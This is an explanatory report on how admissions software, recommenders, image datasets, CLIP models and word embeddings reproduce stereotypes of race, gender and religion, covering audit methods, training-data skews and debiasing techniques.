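# How recommender systems, moderation tools and machine learning reproduce stereotypes of race, gender and religion

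## What algorithmic bias, stereotype and hegemony mean

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats or portrays social groups that people have grounds to call unfair. These systems rank job applicants, choose which video a person sees next, remove posts and write text. Most work from records of what people have done or written, and those records contain stereotypes, which are generalised beliefs that tie a social group to certain traits, roles or behaviour. Algorithmic bias became an academic subject in the 1990s, but one of its clearest cases is older and does not involve machine learning.

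### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. Staff rejected about three-quarters of applicants on paper, which took a lot of time, and Franglen also hoped a program would remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his fellow assessors graded the forms and wrote rules to imitate them. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that when the program and the assessors graded the same applicants in 1979, their grades agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

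The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or not. A non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points, and being a woman cost 3 on average. In November 1986 a senior lecturer, Joe Collier, happened to walk past an office where an administrator was running the program. Collier asked him to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a woman who was not white. The score went from 19 to 37, and since a high score was a bad one, the same candidate went from interview to rejection, as Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls. The gap of 18 points is what the two penalties add up to. (IEEE Spectrum describes points taken off, where Collier saw them added; the sizes match.)

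Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body, which investigated and found that the school had discriminated. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, *St George's Medical School* (1988), the Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and the school accepted that the allegations were proven. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

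The editorial points out that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was already in the system. "Reproduction" here means that a system takes a pattern from past human decisions and applies it to new people at roughly its original strength. The school read the program's high agreement with its assessors as proof that it worked, but the figure measured only how closely the program copied them. If assessors discriminate, a program can agree with them that closely only by discriminating too. When an internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen assured the committee that they came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

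Westminster Medical School, also in London, had a worse record than St George's. Five per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 12% at St George's. The habits of St George's selectors were discovered because someone had written them down as numbers.

Those numbers give a simple way to introduce some terms. In simplified form, the program computed

s = a + 15n + 3w

where *a* stands for everything else on the form, *n* is 1 for a non-European name and 0 otherwise, and *w* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The result *s* is the score. The school interviewed applicants whose score fell below some cut-off, the threshold, so an applicant with a non-European name had to do 15 points better on the rest of the form to get the same answer. The whole formula is a model: a rule that turns facts about a case into an output. The old gradings that Franglen studied are the training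 data. Surname and birthplace are proxies, features that are not themselves race but correlate with it.

Franglen chose his program's weights by hand, but in machine learning a computer finds them by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs match the training data as closely as possible. A large model has billions of weights, and none is labelled "non-Caucasian". Nobody can tell how such a model treats women or minorities by glancing at its weights, so much of the evidence comes from audits, in which people, usually outsiders, test a system's behaviour from its inputs and outputs.

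### Where bias comes from and what harm it does

In statistics, "bias" has a narrower technical meaning, an error that leans consistently one way. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) summarises the framework of Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote the founding work on bias in computer systems. They call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. Under this definition, a consistent error that wrongs nobody is not bias, and neither is an unfair result that never recurs.

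They traced bias to three sources. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes that predate the software, as at St George's. Technical bias comes from design problems. Computerised punch-card voting in the United States, for example, was especially confusing for less-educated voters, who were more likely to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the society around a system differ from what its designers had in mind. American educational software that rewards competition, for instance, can disadvantage pupils raised in a culture that prizes cooperation. The sources can combine in one product, and the remedy depends on which of them is at work, because better engineering does little about prejudice that the software accurately reproduces.

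Researchers also distinguish between allocative and representational harms. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, credit the distinction to Solon Barocas and colleagues. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, brought it to a large audience in a 2017 lecture that Gizmodo reported. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity. Crawford's example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Such harms are usually easier to count than representational harms, which lie in how a system portrays a group, whether or not anyone loses a loan or a job over it. Google Photos caused a representational harm when it labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas".

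Much of the literature leaves representational harm vague. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise definition for systems that generate language. It distinguishes what an output does as an utterance from its effects in the world. An output stereotypes a group if it presents the members as alike and as different from other groups, and implies that the shared trait marks a genuine member. A stereotype can therefore be flattering, as with the "model minority" image of Asian Americans. Demeaning output disempowers a group by setting it apart, but does not imply that a trait marks a genuine member. Erasure denies real differences, for instance by insisting that bisexuality does not exist.

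Corvi and colleagues hold that the harm of such output is that it reinforces an unjust social hierarchy, and that this happens as soon as a system produces it. This is disputable because it makes the harm true by definition, before anyone has read the text. Whether readers then change their beliefs or treat someone worse is a separate question that only studies of readers can settle.

### Hegemony and controlling images

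"Hegemonic" describes stereotypes that matter far more than others because they are tied to who holds power. The belief that Black men are dangerous, for example, has long served to excuse how police and employers treat them, whereas the belief that accountants are dull has little to do with power.

The idea of hegemony comes from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926. In the *Prison Notebooks*, Gramsci asked why people so often put up with an order that works against them. He argued that a ruling group seldom rules by force alone. Schools, churches and newspapers spread the group's view of the world until it passes for common sense, and people consent to arrangements they no longer recognize as human choices.

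Stuart Hall, a Jamaican-born British cultural theorist, applied this to race and the mass media. In a 1981 essay, he distinguished overt racism, where someone argues openly for a racist position, from inferential racism, where a news report relies on an unstated premise about race, even if the journalist holds no racist opinions. The idea applies to machine learning because a model trained on such reports also learns from their premises. Hall also argued that viewers can accept, adapt or reject a message.

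In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins describes "controlling images" of Black women, among them the mammy, the matriarch, the welfare mother and the jezebel, and ties each to a social arrangement it helps to excuse. The image of the mammy, a servant devoted to her white employers, made badly paid domestic work look like affection, while that of the welfare mother made poverty look like the fault of poor women. Collins argues that such images make racism, sexism and poverty seem a natural part of everyday life.

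A hegemonic stereotype supports the position of a dominant group and passes for common sense. Both claims need evidence, and testing a system's output provides only some of it. An auditor can count how often a language model makes the nurse a woman, but this does not show who gains from the association or whether readers take it for granted. The political scientist James C. Scott criticized the theory of hegemony in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), arguing that people without power often go along in public with a story they mock in private, so outward acceptance proves little about belief. The same difficulty applies to claims that a machine's output is hegemonic.

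### Benjamin's claim and what would count against it

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin brought these ideas together in *Race After Technology* (2019). She calls the problem "the New Jim Code", after Jim Crow, the regime of racial segregation in the American South. Benjamin argues that new technologies can reflect and renew old racial hierarchies while the people who sell and use them consider them fairer than what they replaced. In her view, the problem goes beyond engineers' mistakes. As Abeba Birhane summarizes the argument in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, bias against racial minorities is often a built-in feature hidden by talk of progress and efficiency. Safiya Noble had made a similar argument about search engines a year earlier. Some critics in this tradition dislike the term "algorithmic bias" because it makes the harm sound like an accident for which nobody is responsible.

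The claim that new tools renew old hierarchies is hard to test as a general account of society, but evidence can test some of its consequences. If it is true, the tools' errors would fall mostly on the groups that earlier institutions treated badly. The disadvantage would persist even if developers removed race or gender from the inputs, because other inputs act as proxies. People who believe a system is neutral would also check it less than they would check a person doing the same work.

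Each of these claims could turn out false. Audits might find no gap between groups, or gaps that favour the historically disadvantaged group. A system might also narrow the gap that human decision-makers left, because a biased program can still be less biased than the committee it replaced. Such evidence would limit the reach of Benjamin's claim without refuting it entirely, since she says that technology can renew hierarchies, not that it always must. Explaining every null result as better-hidden bias would make the claim untestable.

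The St George's case fits most of this account. The program marked down the same groups that the selectors had, it did so through names, and many staff did not know what it contained. The case differs in that the program made the discrimination provable. Discrimination was common in British medical schools at the time, but at St George's, Collier could test the program and the Commission could inspect it.

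### The systems and the ways to audit them

This report refers to three kinds of system throughout. A recommender selects and orders items such as videos, songs or products for each user by predicting what that user will click on, watch or buy. A moderation tool looks for posts that may break a platform's rules, and removes them, hides them or passes them to a human reviewer. A large language model is trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, and is usually trained further to follow instructions. It can therefore write answers, stories and assessments of people.

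Collier used a swap test in that office, changing only the marker of identity and comparing the results. The method predates its use on computers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers pairs of invented résumés that differed only in the name. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, about the same increase as eight extra years of experience would bring. Because only the name varied, it must have caused the difference, but what employers inferred from it is less certain. In *Testing discrimination in practice*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that a name may also suggest social class or simply be unfamiliar.

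A deeper difficulty is deciding what to hold constant. In another study they describe, 38 trained testers with matched ages, scripts and clothes bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships, and the dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. The researchers did not try to equalise accents. Arguably they were right, since accent is part of what people understand by race, but the same could be said of clothes and manner. A test that equalises all of these captures only part of what people understand by race and probably understates discrimination. It is best read as a check on whether the decision-maker reacts to the marker itself. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so an auditor has to repeat each swap many times.

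Auditors often test recommenders with simulated accounts. A script might register an account as a young man, watch certain videos and record what the platform recommends next, then repeat the process with an account that differs only in its stated gender or in the videos watched. Comparing the two isolates the effect of one trait or habit, which is rarely possible with data from real users. This method does not establish what real people see, because they have years of history and do not click like scripts. Some auditors therefore recruit volunteers and collect what appears on their screens, although this gives the auditors less control.

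Scraping is a simpler method, in which the auditor enters queries or prompts without any user profile, collects the output and counts who appears in it and how. It suits the study of representational harm, but the count means little without a standard to compare it with. If 30% of the pictures for an occupation show women, that may be too low compared with an equal split but about right compared with the actual workforce. Crawford asked whose idea of neutrality is at work when such results are corrected, and scraping can't answer that. Scraped output also doesn't show who saw the pictures.

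Records of real decisions give the most direct evidence of actual harm, but outsiders seldom get them, and they can also mislead. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 10%, and that most women who apply have a risk near 2% and most men a risk near 8%. Women who get loans will then default less often than men who do. A researcher who sees only the default rates may conclude that the bank set a stricter standard for women, though it applied the same threshold to everyone. Records may also lack outcomes for people who were rejected. St George's, for example, could not know how the applicants it turned away would have done at the school. Moderation largely avoids this problem, because people can judge a removed post as well as a published one. An auditor can compare false positives, acceptable posts that a system flags or removes, across groups, provided that the judges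 label posts fairly.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that no single test certifies a system as fair, and that a system can pass one test and fail another. Audits also cover some groups and languages much more than others. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms. The most common method was scraping without a user profile, used in 87 studies, while 48 collected output for users with particular characteristics and 32 relied on volunteers or other recruits. Only 46 audits examined any group attribute. Of these, 38 covered gender (nearly always as two categories), 17 covered race and three covered religion. About three-quarters of all the audits used English, and none focused on Hindi. There is therefore much less evidence about religious stereotypes, especially outside the West, than about gender.

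## What the training data record and leave out

An audit of a finished system shows how it treats people but seldom why. Where developers publish their training data, researchers can look for the cause there. People who defend biased output often argue that the data merely reflect society, so a model trained on them repeats unwelcome facts. Tracing how a dataset is made helps to test that argument. People write the text or take the photographs, a developer decides what to collect, people label it, and filters then discard much of the material.

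### Who writes and who is photographed

Most large language models learn from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and from smaller sources that developers trust more, such as Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews who writes the trusted sources. Men outnumber women among Wikipedia's editors, few editors come from rural areas, and a small number of people write most of the content. The ten people English Wikipedia mentions most are seven US presidents, two figures of Christianity and one woman, the British queen. OpenWebText, a copy of the corpus behind OpenAI's early GPT-2 model, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men. The most common sites in that corpus are British and American news outlets. In 2018, racial minorities made up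 17% of US newsroom staff but 37% of the US population.

The wider web also overrepresents the United States. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents that Google researchers extracted from one snapshot of Common Crawl. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of its pages. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, since a Nigerian newspaper may well rent a server in the United States.

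The most thorough count of people in training photographs covers LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million web images with their alt text, the short description that a page's author attaches to a picture. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to find nearly 200 million people in the collection and label their apparent gender and race. The software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women. It labelled 28% as white, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group, but could not assign a race in more than half of the cases. The racial figures would be approximate even if people did the labelling, because two human annotators agreed with each other barely more often than they did with the software.

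### Categories and captions

Older image datasets sorted pictures into fixed categories. The best known, ImageNet, has 14 million images in 21,841 categories and helped start the current era of machine learning. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, then gathered matching pictures from the web and paid online workers to check them. A dictionary should include insults and the many words for people whose meaning a photograph can't show. But when such a word becomes an image category, people have to choose faces to match it, and a model trained on those choices learns to apply the word to new faces.

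*Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) reports that ImageNet's own team later concluded that only 158 of its 2,832 categories of person should remain. Prabhu and Birhane examined 80 Million Tiny Images, which used the same dictionary as ImageNet and had never been audited. They found pictures filed under racial and misogynistic slurs, including the N-word. The curators withdrew the dataset when the press covered a draft of the paper. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the explanation for the withdrawal was that the dataset was too large, and its pictures (32 by 32 pixels) too small, for people to check by eye. Another collection, Tencent ML-Images, still contained at least 315 categories that ImageNet's curators had rejected, including "bad person" and "fornicatress".

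LAION has no fixed categories, so it avoids the dictionary's insulting headings, but its images are labelled with whatever web authors happened to write. Girrbach and colleagues selected images whose alt text contained any of 63 words related to crime and compared the people in them with those in the whole dataset. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often than their overall share would predict, and Black people 51% more often, while white and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. Men were over-represented by 57%. The count does not separate suspects from victims or police officers, so it measures how often a group appears in images with crime-related alt text, not how often captions accuse anyone.

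Girrbach and colleagues also looked for the topics most distinctive of each group. For Middle Eastern men these included Islam, weapons and the military. For white people they included ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which are not specific to any ethnic group. The researchers take this as a sign that the dataset treats white people as the default. If they are right, it is a good example of a hegemonic pattern in data, because white people represent people in general while other groups are reduced to topics such as conflict or food.

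### Blocklists and quality filters

Raw web text contains a lot of pornography, spam and computer code, so developers have to filter it. The crudest tool is a blocklist. C4's developers deleted every document that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. This removed medical pages that mentioned sex along with the pornography. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to catch documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample checked by hand, 36% of the deleted documents that mentioned "gay" were harmless, as were 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian".

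The blocklist also removed documents in some dialects far more often than in others. African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to estimate each document's dialect and found that the blocklist had deleted 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with 6.2% of those in English associated with white speakers. Part of the problem is that a word on the list can be inoffensive among the people who use it, such as a slur that its targets have reclaimed.

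A "quality" filter works by comparison. The developer collects one pile of trusted text and one pile of random web pages, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The filter for GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, used logistic regression, which computes

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each *x* is the number of times a word or short phrase occurs in the document, each *w* is a weight learned from the two piles, and *b* is a constant. Phrases typical of the trusted pile push the score towards 1. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter with Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as the trusted pile, and it put 91.7% of test documents in the right pile. As with the admissions program at St George's, that figure measures only resemblance to the chosen examples.

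They then ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points above one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The scores did not correspond to ratings of news outlets' accuracy or to literary prizes. The study measured schools' neighbourhoods rather than individual authors, so it gives more evidence about class and region than about race.

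### The scarcity of African American English

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended the count of African American English to 12 published corpora. The dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general corpora, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus restricted to educational pages that served as a baseline. A fair share is hard to estimate. Roughly one American in eight is Black, but not all Black Americans speak the dialect, many who do switch to standard English in public writing, and people worldwide write English web pages. Even with generous allowances for these factors, 0.18% looks very low.

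The real share may be lower still. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to check texts from C4 that the classifier had flagged. They found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of them, and the rate was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier may also miss genuine examples, which would make its estimate too low. Of the texts in the filtered C4 that did contain features of the dialect, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were posts by corporate social media accounts that had borrowed the style to sell things. About 12% of the flagged documents overlapped with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this material therefore learns the dialect largely from imitations and lyrics.

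The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the genuine-looking texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with each other on this question no more than expected by chance, so the figure is weak evidence.

Filters explain only part of the scarcity of African American English. Thirteen of the 16 automated filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove it than mainstream white English. But it makes up 0.07% of C4 and would have made up only 0.11% without the blocklist. Most of the loss happens earlier, in what gets onto the web and into the crawl. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation in the dialect higher than tweets and lyrics, but few such transcripts exist online.

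All of these corpora are public, but the companies behind leading commercial models do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot repeat the count on them. Newer filters often use a language model to rate each page, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the loss of minority dialects as an unsolved problem in filtering.

### Do the data mirror society?

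Some skews in the data match the facts. Every US president has been a man, so a corpus that links the office with men is accurate. The mirror argument is strongest here, since a developer who removed that link would be falsifying the record. But the argument does not justify using a true record to judge new people, as St George's did with its selectors' old gradings.

In other cases the skew exceeds anything in the statistics. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, chose age because it can be checked against a census. Women and men in the US workforce have shown no systematic age difference since at least 2009, yet women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every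 census year examined, but men looked older in Google's images. The comparison is by industry because the census data did not break occupations down by both age and gender. The apparent age gap was larger for occupations with higher status and pay, though the correlations were weak (around 0.1).

Text showed the same pattern. In GPT-2, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with age, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models behaved similarly. Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT, using GPT-4o mini, write about 34,500 résumés for invented applicants with male or female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT graded the résumés, it gave older men the highest scores, but it scored young women above young men. In an experiment with 459 Americans, people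 who had just looked up a picture of a woman in an occupation guessed an age for its workers that was 1.75 years lower than a control group's guess. Those who had looked up a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. No real difference in the workforce explains these effects, though they are modest and the models are several generations old.

A skew can also come from whoever produced the record. On IMDb, the film database, actresses and other female celebrities are on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. These ages are accurate, but they reflect the film industry's preferences about who becomes famous, and a dataset of famous faces extends those preferences to women in general. Dodge and colleagues found an even clearer case in C4. Of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was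 4.5 points in articles from the New York Times, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. Neither outlet is a neutral standard, but the difference between them shows that the gap depends heavily on who produced the text and does not simply mirror society.

Models absorb such skews. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model trained on C4 favoured "Jewish" over "Arab" people, but they did not show that the corpus caused it. Girrbach and colleagues came closer to measuring the link. For thousands of words such as "sailor", they measured how often LAION paired the word with women and how strongly models trained on LAION or similar data associated the two. The skew in the data predicted 60 to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. Their result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white.

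### What more data and better selection fixed

The best-known repair was to software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but below 1% for lighter-skinned men. The usual test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so such a gap could go unnoticed. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore had to assemble their own test photographs, of members of parliament in African and European countries. A follow-up audit in 2019 found that all three companies had sharply reduced the gap. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues credit the 2018 study with helping to establish algorithmic auditing as a field.

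Those error rates are out of date. The gender classifier that Girrbach and colleagues built for LAION was 97.2% accurate, and in a human check of 648 pictures from seven racial groups, it never mistook a man for a woman or the reverse. But it was trained on pictures on which three other models agreed, which favours clear cases, and it recognised only two genders. Microsoft, one of the companies in the 2018 test, announced in 2022 that it would stop offering gender guesses from faces.

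More data alone has had less predictable effects. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, places pictures and captions in a common space of numbers, so that a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. To classify a face, a tester supplies candidate captions such as "a photo of a criminal" and computes

p_j = e^(100·c_j) / Σ_k e^(100·c_k)

where *c_j* is the similarity between the face and caption *j*, and *p_j* is the probability of that caption. The factor of 100 makes the method very sensitive. If one caption leads another by only 0.02 in similarity, it becomes about seven times as probable.

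In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), OpenAI tested the model with ordinary labels for race and gender and seven others, including "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal". CLIP gave one of those seven labels to about 14% of Black faces and to under 8% of the faces in every other group. Birhane and colleagues used the same seven labels but only one harmless alternative, "human being". They tested versions of CLIP trained on 400 million and on 2 billion LAION images, using 597 portraits of volunteers in identical grey T-shirts. The table shows the share of men whom three of the models labelled "criminal", first for the smaller dataset and then for the larger.

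| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller model) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller model) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger model) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

More data made the larger model much worse and the two smaller ones better, at least in absolute terms. The gap between Black and white men grew from 4 to 16 points in the larger model and from 10 to 46 points in ViT-B-32, even though the overall rate in ViT-B-32 fell. The gap shrank slightly in ViT-B-16. When the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the study, it claimed that larger datasets make the "criminal" label more likely for people of colour, but this holds only for the larger model. Birhane and colleagues warn that the results are brittle and that different labels or wording could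 reverse them.

The larger collection also differed in how its images were selected. LAION's makers had used CLIP to keep only images that fitted their alt text, which *Multimodal datasets* (2021) criticised because CLIP was already known to mislabel Black faces. For the larger collection, they lowered the required similarity from 0.3 to 0.28. An earlier audit by Birhane and others found hateful content at a rate nearly 12% higher in the larger set, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Because size and selection changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

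Larger training datasets may reflect people's prejudices about faces more faithfully. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that the more data a CLIP model had learned from, the more its biased impressions of faces resembled those that people form. This resemblance does not mean that the data reflect the character of the people pictured more faithfully.

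Selecting training images carefully has also had mixed results. *DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of choosing training images, produced models that classified at most 0.1% of the faces in any group as non-human. The "gorilla" error had also almost vanished in Birhane's audit. But the DataComp models misclassified 20.7% of Black men and 19.3% of East Asian men as women, possibly because the project had blurred the faces in its images to protect privacy.

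Associations with crime have persisted despite these repairs. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked an image model to make people in photographs look innocent or criminal, and for "criminal" it kept adding mugshot backgrounds and police booking placards. Captioned pictures of criminals probably usually look like this, since the police take many of them. The researchers had to forbid these props before they could study the faces.

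Where web text is scarce, developers increasingly have language models write training data, and the generated text can add stereotypes. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generated text for Indian languages, found strong Hindu–Muslim stereotypes in its blog posts, textbook passages and how-to articles.

Adding text in African American English would not be a simple remedy either. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without its speakers' consent could expose private writing and spread more caricature. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A model can still need examples of the dialect in its training data to interpret what speakers write, even if they prefer replies in mainstream English.

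## How language models learn stereotypes of race, gender and religion

A language model writes using numbers computed from its training text, without looking up the text itself. These numbers retain stereotypes because words for a group repeatedly appear near the same other words in the text. Researchers first studied this in word vectors, which are simpler than today's language models and easier to measure.

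### From neighbouring words to geometry

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers (often 300 of them) that represents one word. The best-known program for making them, word2vec, starts with random numbers and reads through a large body of text. In one version, it takes each word *w* in turn and predicts the words around it with

P(c | w) = e^(u_c·v_w) / Σ_k e^(u_k·v_w)

Here *v_w* is the vector of the current word and *u_c* is the vector of a possible neighbour *c*. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and the sum runs over every word *k* in the vocabulary. After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the neighbours that did occur more probable.

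Nothing in this procedure refers explicitly to gender or race. The program predicts a word's neighbours from *v_w* alone, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. If "nurse" and "receptionist" both often occur near "she" and "her", training moves their vectors in the same direction, because both vectors have to make those words probable. This happens even if "nurse" and "receptionist" never appear in the same sentence.

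The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Counting how often words appear side by side is a misleading way to detect stereotypes, though it is simpler than comparing word vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". This is because writers tend not to state what they expect readers to assume. The vector for "nurse" draws on all the word's contexts, and it lies closer to female words than to male ones. Word vectors can therefore reflect the unstated premises that Stuart Hall described in news reports.

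### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to look for associations that people may not report. It measures how fast people pair concepts, for example names with pleasant or unpleasant words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it to word vectors by replacing reaction times with cosines. Their test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word *w* gets the score

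s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

and the effect size is

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of the scores of all target words

Suppose X holds two men's names, Y two women's names, A words about careers and B words about family. The men's names score 0.10 and 0.14, and the women's score −0.06 and −0.02. The means, 0.12 and −0.04, differ by 0.16. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.095, so *d* is about 1.68, which is large because *d* cannot exceed 2. But if all four scores were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.68. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate, so it can be large even when the differences in cosine are tiny.

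Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors made from web text with GloVe, another widely used program. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and men's names were closer to career words while women's were closer to family words. For 50 occupations, the similarity of the occupation's name to female words predicted the percentage of US workers in it who were women. The vectors contained harmless preferences, racial prejudice and accurate labour statistics in the same form. The mirror argument fits the occupations well but not the names, because no fact about people called Jamal makes the name unpleasant.

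The test's results can depend on the word lists. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods* tested Icelandic vectors and found an effect size of 0.02 with one list linking gender with mathematics and art, but about 0.9 with two revised lists. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and others that the test systematically overestimates bias. The test also doesn't show which group drives the result, because *d* is a difference of differences. A positive *d* for names could mean that one set is close to pleasant words or that the other is close to unpleasant ones. *ML-EAT* (2024) addresses this problem by reporting the test at several levels.

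The vectors can also contain associations that match no one's opinion. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reports that people rate the verb "cause" as neutral, although it mostly occurs with words that share the same emotional tone. So vectors are better evidence of how people write about a group than of what they would say they believe about it.

With that caution, researchers can use the method to compare places and periods. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the test to 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 language collections from Common Crawl, and found stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. The word lists were translated from English, though, and may work better for societies that resemble the United States. Nikhil Garg and colleagues, in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*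 (2017), made vectors from a century of American text. Changes in the vectors closely tracked census changes in occupations and population, and reflected the women's movement of the 1960s and Asian immigration. Some stereotypes weakened while others grew stronger. A model's associations therefore depend partly on the age of its training text.

### Analogies and the attempt to remove bias

Word vectors became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the same arithmetic on vectors trained on Google News turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker".

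To see how common stereotyped analogies were, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and ten American crowdworkers judged each pair. At least five of the ten called 29 pairs stereotyped, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, and 72 appropriate, such as queen–king. Analogies are a poor measure of how sexist word vectors are, because the procedure only returns pairs of different words. It could never return doctor–doctor, even if that was the best answer. Occupations provided better evidence. The researchers measured how far each occupation leaned towards "she" or "he", and the results had a correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of stereotypes and 0.81 with results from vectors that a different program made from web text.

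They also proposed a repair. From ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father, they computed a gender direction *g*, a vector of length 1. Then they removed each neutral word's component along it:

v′ = v − (v·g)g

and rescaled the result to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", kept their gender. Afterwards "nurse" was exactly as close to "he" as to "she", and the vectors still did well on standard tests of word meaning.

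Race and religion involve more than two groups, so a single direction isn't enough. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended the repair to such cases in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, whose title is an example of the analogies they set out to remove. The repair again caused little loss in performance on standard language tasks.

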